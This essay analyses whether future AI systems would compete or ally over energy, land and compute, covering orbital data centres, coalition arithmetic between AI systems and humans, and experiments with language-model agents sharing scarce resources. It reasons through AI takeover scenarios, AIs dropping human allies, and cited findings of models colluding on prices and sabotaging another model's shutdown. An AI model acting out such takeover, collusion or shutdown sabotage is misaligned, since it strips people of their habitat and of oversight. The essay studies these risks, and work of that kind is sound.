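The first reader imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Saving eight billion people is worth eight million stars to this AI. If about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, a month's delay would put a tenth of a galaxy, or some 10 billion stars, out of reach, so the AI would let everyone die. It would spare them only if extra stars mattered less to it the more it had. Many human wants work that way, since a second house is usually worth less to its owner than the first, but nobody knows whether an AI's would.

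People might also survive without their habitat. Greenblatt says an AI that cared very little about people could let the oceans boil and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running them as software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. He thinks preserving the Earth would use more than a shelter would, but still probably less than a billionth.

### Data centres in orbit

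Companies have begun to move computing into space. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC, the American agency that licenses satellite radio frequencies, to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX described the plan as a first step towards a civilisation that can use all the sun's power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the application on 25 November. The satellites, called Starmind, are to be 70 to 75 metres long and fly 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

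The licence sets launch deadlines, although SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual ones. The company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that nine companies plan orbital data centres and that astronomers are dismayed. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

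Google is testing the idea on a much smaller scale. Its first Project Suncatcher satellite, about the size of a refrigerator, reached orbit on 1 October 2026, according to project lead Travis Beals in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). By the end of the month, it had sent back an answer from an AI model. Beals (2026) called this the first answer from a data-centre chip of Google's type in orbit, in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The start-up Starcloud had already run a model in space on an Nvidia chip. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them.

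Sunlight is what makes space attractive for AI computing. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, explain that a solar panel in the right orbit is almost never in shade and receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth. Google's chips also tolerated radiation well in a proton beam test, where their memory first showed irregularities at nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit.

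Heat is harder to deal with. Smith writes that orbital data centres need no cooling water because space is so cold, but the cold is only part of the explanation. On Earth, moving air or water carries heat away from servers. A vacuum has neither, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. Heat can leave a satellite only as radiation, at a rate of

*P* = *εσAT*⁴,

where *A* is the radiating area, *T* its temperature in kelvins, *σ* the constant from the Earth's energy balance and *ε* a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 27 °C, a thin radiator gives off about 410 watts per square metre from each side. An AI chip that uses 700 watts therefore needs a little under one square metre of two-sided radiator. If all the world's data centres moved to orbit, they would need roughly 70 square kilometres of radiators and, at 300 watts per square metre, about 180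 square kilometres of solar panels.

Much of the difficulty in cooling chips in space is moving heat from a small chip to a large surface. A flat panel that absorbed 90 per cent of the sunlight and radiated evenly from both sides would settle at about 58 °C. Running chips on the panel's own electricity would not change this, because that energy would have become heat in the panel anyway. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) therefore combines the solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel.

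Present satellites are far from that. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that heat limits Google's four chips to 15-minute runs, and that the radiators are among the heaviest parts. In *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues present data from a Chinese satellite showing that heat and energy limit how much computing it can do. They also had to find ways to resume a model's half-finished work after overheating interrupted it. Nobody can normally repair satellite hardware after launch.

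Launch costs are the other obstacle. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project that launching a kilogram could cost 200 dollars or less by about 2035, if SpaceX's Starship rocket flies some 180 times a year. Launch would then cost at least 810 dollars a year per kilowatt of solar power, not counting the satellites themselves, while American data centres pay 570 to 3,000 dollars a year per kilowatt of electricity. Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years.

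If a satellite lasts five years, those figures imply a mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At 100 tonnes per flight, 180 flights a year would add about 0.9 gigawatts of computing, compared with the 55 gigawatts data centres on Earth now draw. In February 2026 SpaceX described an ambition to launch a million tonnes a year, which it said would add 100 gigawatts annually.

### Would machines use up the Earth first?

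Data centres in orbit take no farmland, and their waste heat goes almost entirely into space. A machine economy that grew there could therefore avoid taking land from humans and heating the Earth, which would otherwise make it dangerous even without pollution. But machines would start on the Earth, where the mines and factories are. The Earth receives only a small share of the sun's light, but that share would be a small part of the sunlight available to machines only once they could collect the rest.

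| Energy the machines can collect | Share needed to grow food for everyone under lamps (60 TW) | Share lost by leaving the Earth's sunlight alone |
|---|---|---|
| 280 TW, from solar farms on all deserts | 21 per cent | All of it |
| 174,000 TW, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 0.03 per cent | All of it |
| 1 per cent of the sun's output | 1.6 parts in 100 billion | 4.5 parts in 100 million |
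| The sun's whole output | 1.6 parts in 10 trillion | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |

An AI with slight concern for people might gladly spare the Earth under the conditions at the bottom of the table, but people would first have to survive the conditions at the top. Christiano and Greenblatt's estimates already account for this by counting the delay, so the objection is mainly about how long it would last.

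Land prices would not push machines into space soon. American cropland costs about 5,800 dollars an acre, so the land needed to produce an average of 1 kilowatt of solar power costs about 140 dollars. Launching satellites at 200 dollars a kilogram would cost about 4,000 dollars per kilowatt. Companies that choose orbit will do so to save on panels and batteries, or to avoid waiting for permits and grid connections. If farmers could refuse to sell, or governments kept panels off farmland, there would be more reason to choose orbit, but only if the machines obeyed the law.

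Suppose the machines had filled the deserts and agreed to stop there. A Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift perhaps 100 tonnes, and making methane from air and water might take twice the energy it releases. If the machines spent a tenth of their 280 TW on rocket fuel, they could launch about 40 TW of satellites a year, leaving aside the energy needed to build them. At that pace, they would need 12 years to put as much power in orbit as solar farms on all the world's fields and pastures would supply. The low orbits Google has in mind have room for only some terawatts, so most of the satellites would have to fly higher.

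With present technology, sparing farmland could delay an AI system by much more than a month. Machines able to take over the world would probably have lighter panels and better rockets, or could build factories on the Moon, where launching takes far less energy. A patient system with no rivals would lose only about one part in a billion of the galaxies it could reach, even if it were delayed by 12 years. If it had a rival whose industry doubled every two years, the same delay would leave it with a sixty-fourth of the rival's industry.

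## Would the same needs make AI systems allies or rivals?

An AI system racing a rival for the same energy may be unwilling to spare the time or land that people need. Yet the inference that AI systems would jointly want to remake the Earth also starts from their shared needs.

Wanting the same thing can also be a reason to fight. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant joked about a pledge by King Francis I of France to want whatever the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V wanted. Both men wanted Milan. They fought four wars, and Charles kept the city. Kant was arguing that the pursuit of happiness could not be a moral law for everyone, because people who all followed it would get in one another's way.

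Each of the two kings wanted Milan for himself, so they wanted different outcomes even though they used the same word. Two of Omohundro's chess robots could be in the same position. If each robot wants to win as many games as possible itself, each has a reason to take the other's compute. If both want robots to win as many games as possible, no matter which robot plays, the weaker player can give its chips to the stronger one without losing anything it values. The robots have the same conditional needs in both cases, but they have a reason to pool their resources only in the second. Copies of one AI model might share a goal like this, or each might care only about its own task.

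### Competition between similar species

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin expected the struggle for life to be hardest between members of the same species, because they live in the same places and eat the same food. He thought closely related species also usually compete harder than distant ones. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested this in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature. Two species each did well alone on bacteria, but when he put them together, one multiplied and the other died out within weeks. When he paired the species that had died out with a third, both survived, because one fed mainly on bacteria floating in the water and the other on yeast at the bottom.

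According to the competitive exclusion principle in ecology, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource cannot live together indefinitely in an unchanging environment, because the more efficient one reduces the supply until the other starves. Something similar could happen to AI systems in a market. Suppose one system earns 12 cents from each kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses and another earns 10. Without either attacking the other, the first can keep expanding until the price rises above 10 cents and the second can no longer afford its power.

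The principle has exceptions. Dozens of plankton species live on the same few nutrients in the sea, partly because conditions change before any one species can crowd out the others. AI systems could also avoid competing in ways that microbes can't, such as by merging or agreeing to divide the supply. Having different needs doesn't make a weaker party safe, either. Dam builders don't compete with salmon for food, but their dams have wiped out many salmon runs. Ecology gives a reason to expect AI systems with identical needs to be rivals, but that doesn't mean they would leave people alone.

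### What could AI systems gain together?

A megawatt that powers one AI system's chips cannot power another's at the same time, so economists call it a rival good. Chips, land and river water are rival goods too. Colder air around every data centre would be a non-rival good, because all the machines could benefit from it at once.

A shared need for power would not by itself make two AI systems allies or rivals. Suppose each uses 1,000 megawatts. If colder air saved each of them 30 megawatts on cooling, both would benefit, so they would share an interest in it. If they instead seized 30 megawatts from a nearby town, they would have to settle who got it. They could split it and both gain, but each would gain more by taking it all.

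Most things AI systems could take from people, such as power stations, mines and farmland, are rival goods. Non-rival gains are harder to find. Colder or drier air would save machines little at present. Fewer limits on building could be worth far more, since a law that allowed one AI system to build on farmland could allow all of them to, but the fields would still be rival goods. Suppose a rule reserves 60 of 100 fields for crops and gives two AI systems 20 each. If they abolished the rule and one could build nine times as fast as the other, the faster system would get 90 fields and the slower one 10, half of what it had before.

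Some AI systems could be worse off if people lost the power to switch machines off, because that power can protect a weak system from a strong one. If people guarantee a weak system 5 units of energy, and it would have a 2 per cent chance of winning all 100 units in a fight without them, it does better while people stay in charge, because the fight would give it only 2 units on average.

### Would they act on a shared interest?

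A group can share an interest and still do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone benefits from a result whether or not they helped achieve it, each member has a reason to leave the work to the others.

Suppose that abolishing a limit on building would be worth 500 units of energy in total to a group of AI systems, and that the campaign would cost 100. The group would gain 400. If it has *n* equal members, each gets 500/*n* of the benefit, so a member would pay for the whole campaign alone only if

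500/*n* > 100.

With four systems, each would get 125 units, so any of them would run the campaign alone if no others contributed. With 50, each would get 10, and none would run it alone. If all 50 contributed 2 units, each would gain more than it gave, but each would gain even more by keeping its 2 units while the others contributed.

Olson thought large groups usually needed force, or rewards that only contributors received, to get their members to contribute. States tax people, for example, and trade associations offer services only to members. AI systems could threaten to cut off access to chips for any system that didn't contribute.

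AI systems might also find cooperation easier than people do. Copies of one model could expect each other to reason the same way, so a copy tempted not to cooperate would have to expect the others not to cooperate either. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make reliable agreements with one another, which would also help. But these agreements might exclude people, who could not prove their intentions by letting others inspect how their minds work.

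Olson's argument suggests that people could struggle to defend their shared interest in breathable air, because almost none of the eight billion would gain enough from a campaign to pay for it alone. Governments can tax them to fund one, but a few large AI systems might still organise more easily.

### Who would be the cheaper ally?

AI systems that can organise still have to choose their allies. Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, and humanity are dividing 100 units of energy. Any two of the three can defeat the third, and humanity needs 5 units. A would get about 50 units by joining B and splitting the energy evenly, but it could keep up to 95 by joining humanity and giving it the 5 units it needs.

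In this case, A would have to give up less to ally with people than with another AI system, because people's needs differ from its own. Similarly, a large party without a majority in parliament may form a coalition with a small party that wants one ministry rather than with its main rival, which would want half of them.

The alliance would not be secure, however. B, left with nothing, could offer A 96 units and keep 4. Both would gain, and people would get nothing. People could then offer B 95 units to change sides. Under any division, some pair can do better by making a different deal, so people would need an alliance that A could not easily leave. A legal system that bound AI systems as well as people might provide one.

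The result also depends on what people bring and what they ask for. Let *p* be the chance that A and the people together defeat B, *c* the number of units people want, and *s* the chance that people later shut A down. Suppose A cares only about its own energy and could count on 50 units from an alliance with B. It then does better with people if

*p* × (1 − *s*) × (100 − *c*) > 50.

| Assumption | What A can expect with people | Better ally for A |
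|---|---|---|
| Victory is certain, people want 5 units and would never shut A down | 95 | People |
| People bring some power, giving A a 75 per cent chance of winning | 71 | People |
| People bring no power, leaving A an even chance against B | 47.5 | B |
| People want 40 units | 60 | People |
| People want 60 units | 40 | B |
| People have a 30 per cent chance of shutting A down | 66.5 | People |
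| People have a 50 per cent chance of shutting A down | 47.5 | B |

Each row after the first changes one assumption. B might also betray A, which would make people more attractive.

An AI system might side with people early on and abandon them later, because people would bring much less power to an alliance once machines could do without them.

People would ask for more if they wanted to keep their habitat than if they wanted only to survive. Solar farms on all the world's deserts, fields and pastures would supply about 760 TW. Keeping panels off the fields and pastures would give up 480 TW of that, or 63 units in every 100. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take about 60 TW, or 8 units. In this example, A would choose B over people who insisted on keeping all their farmland, but might choose people who agreed to live on food grown indoors. If the machines could collect much more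 energy in space, even the 480 TW given up to spare farmland would be a small part of the total.

The example also assumes that A gains nothing when B gets energy. If A instead values each unit B receives at a fraction *k* of a unit of its own, joining B is worth 50 + 50*k* to A, which is more than 95 only if *k* is above 0.9. The two AI systems would need almost identical goals for A to prefer B to people who were strong, trustworthy and content with 5 units. Copies of one model might have goals that similar, but two systems that shared only a need for electricity would not.

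### How do language models share a limited resource?

Experiments with language models give some evidence of what happens when AI systems need the same thing. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a language model catch fish from the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave behind doubles by the next month, up to that limit. When the lake is full, they can catch a total of 50 tonnes a month without reducing the stock. If less than 5 tonnes remains, the fishery collapses. In two other versions, the agents share a pasture or a river.

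Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, the now long outdated GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Many of the others used it up in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell to 33 per cent.

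Many of the agents seemed not to foresee what their catches would do to the lake. It helped considerably to warn them that the shared resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives this instruction. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites another experiment from 2025, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

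Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues come closer to the question of physical needs in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), an experiment in which four copies of a model had to keep their own electricity running. Each copy had a private battery and needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve, or 11 in total. The researchers told the copies in the prompt that the reserve was limited and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity, but did not tell them to protect it. The copies could not communicate with one another.

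The reserve refilled itself fastest when half full. If *S* is the energy in it, *K* its capacity and *r* its renewal rate, it gained

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

each day, or at most *rK*/4. The researchers changed *r* and left the agents' needs alone. When the reserve could replace 13.75 kilowatt-hours a day, all three models tested kept it healthy. When it could replace only 9.17, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, usually within 20 of the 24 rounds. They could have avoided this by switching off less important equipment or sharing more of their daytime surplus.

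Selfishness alone does not explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's results at 95 per cent of the previous round's. At 90 per cent, they would have drained it, much as the models did. A result ten rounds away keeps 60 per cent of its value at the higher rate and 35 per cent at the lower one. Poor planning or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern. Longer reasoning greatly helped Google's Gemini but not the GPT or Grok models.

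Making rules may help AI agents when there is enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five fishing agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. When the lake could supply 50 units, making laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the supply fell to 28, enough for four agents but not five, the agents almost always failed with or without laws.

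The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely agreed to it. In a replay of one such law, 8 per cent of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would come later. Although the agents shared a need, their votes depended on who would survive. One model approved 85 per cent of its own proposals to remove another agent, but 3 per cent of its proposals to remove itself. When runs started with 100 units in a common treasury, the agents proposed almost no expulsions, and 27.5 per cent of those runs avoided starvation.

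Other experiments show AI systems acting together. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite studies in which language models running competing businesses coordinated prices or divided a market between them without being instructed to. Sellers can share an interest in high prices, at their customers' expense. Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an attempt to shut down another model when they had nothing to lose by it. That is better evidence than the fishing experiments provide that AI systems might side with one another against people, but it doesn't show that they would do so because they need the same electricity.

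None of these experiments reveals much about AI systems with lasting goals of their own. The researchers assigned the roles and wrote the instructions, and an agent that lost its fish or electricity was only removed from a simulation. In Rehm's study, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. The resource experiments also gave every agent the same basic needs, so they did not test whether an AI system would prefer an ally with different needs.

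### What do AI companies do?

The companies that build AI also need the same things and compete for them. *How Big Tech learned to speak FERC* (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are each spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, data centres and electricity. Compute is scarce even inside these companies. The Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google paid 2.7 billion dollars in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Google cut his team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI.

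Competitors sometimes work together to get more of a rival good. Clark and colleagues report that companies run by Elon Musk and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cooperated to secure compute. Competition for chips would ease if they became plentiful, even though each chip would still be a rival good. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut in 2027.

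Connections to the electricity grid are another scarce resource. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, report that developers in some parts of the United States wait up to seven years for one. In October 2025 the government asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to speed up the process. Latitude Media reviewed the responses. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google agreed that the existing process was holding AI back, but the AI companies disagreed about who should go ahead of whom and who should pay:

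- OpenAI wanted a federal fast lane for projects above 250 megawatts, while Meta warned against a single national solution.
- OpenAI wanted priority for data centres that could reduce their power use when the grid was under strain. Meta objected that many data centres could not do this.
- Google and OpenAI supported making large users pay for grid upgrades. Microsoft was willing to pay in advance but wanted the money back over time.

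All of these companies need electricity for the same purpose, and a faster process could help them all. Their disagreements arise because only one company can have a given place in the queue.

Power companies have behaved similarly. *The new energy permitting bill to feed the AI boom* (Blum, 2026) reports that fossil-fuel and clean-energy producers have united behind a bill in Congress to speed up permits for everything from gas pipelines to solar farms. They compete for customers, but both want to build faster. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a letter in which a coalition of groups asked Congress for quicker permits so that American companies could build data centres. Johnson opposes the bill and calls the groups fronts for the data centre industry.

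Olson's argument helps explain why these companies do not leave the lobbying to one another. There are few of them, and each has a lot to gain. If faster permits added 0.1 per cent to the value of data centres worth 200 billion dollars, the owner would gain 200 million dollars. Cama (2026) reports in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* that Pacific Gas and Electric, the energy sector's biggest spender on federal lobbying, spent 3.5 million dollars on all issues between April and June. More than 200 companies and groups lobbied on data centres in those months, compared with fewer than 100 a year earlier.

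Working together has not got data centre developers everything they wanted. In June 2026, FERC told six grid operators to show that they had suitable rules. By the end of November, data centres were still not getting the federal fast lane they had hoped for (Allsup, 2026, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*), and the rules developers faced had become more fragmented than ever.

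The alliances also include people who don't need compute themselves. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, describes a new group that hopes to prevent bans on building data centres in seven states. Its backers are OpenAI, the investors SoftBank and Blackstone, the data centre operator QTS, and unions of electricians, plumbers and other building workers. The companies want data centres and the unions want jobs building them. Their different needs make them useful to each other, much as people could be useful to A.

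These alliances show that competitors can unite over a rule and still fight over the resources it opens to them. The alliances are weak evidence about AI systems with goals of their own, because people run the companies and unions, and courts can enforce their agreements. The directors, workers and customers also need food and breathable air, so none of them would gain from permission to ruin the human habitat.
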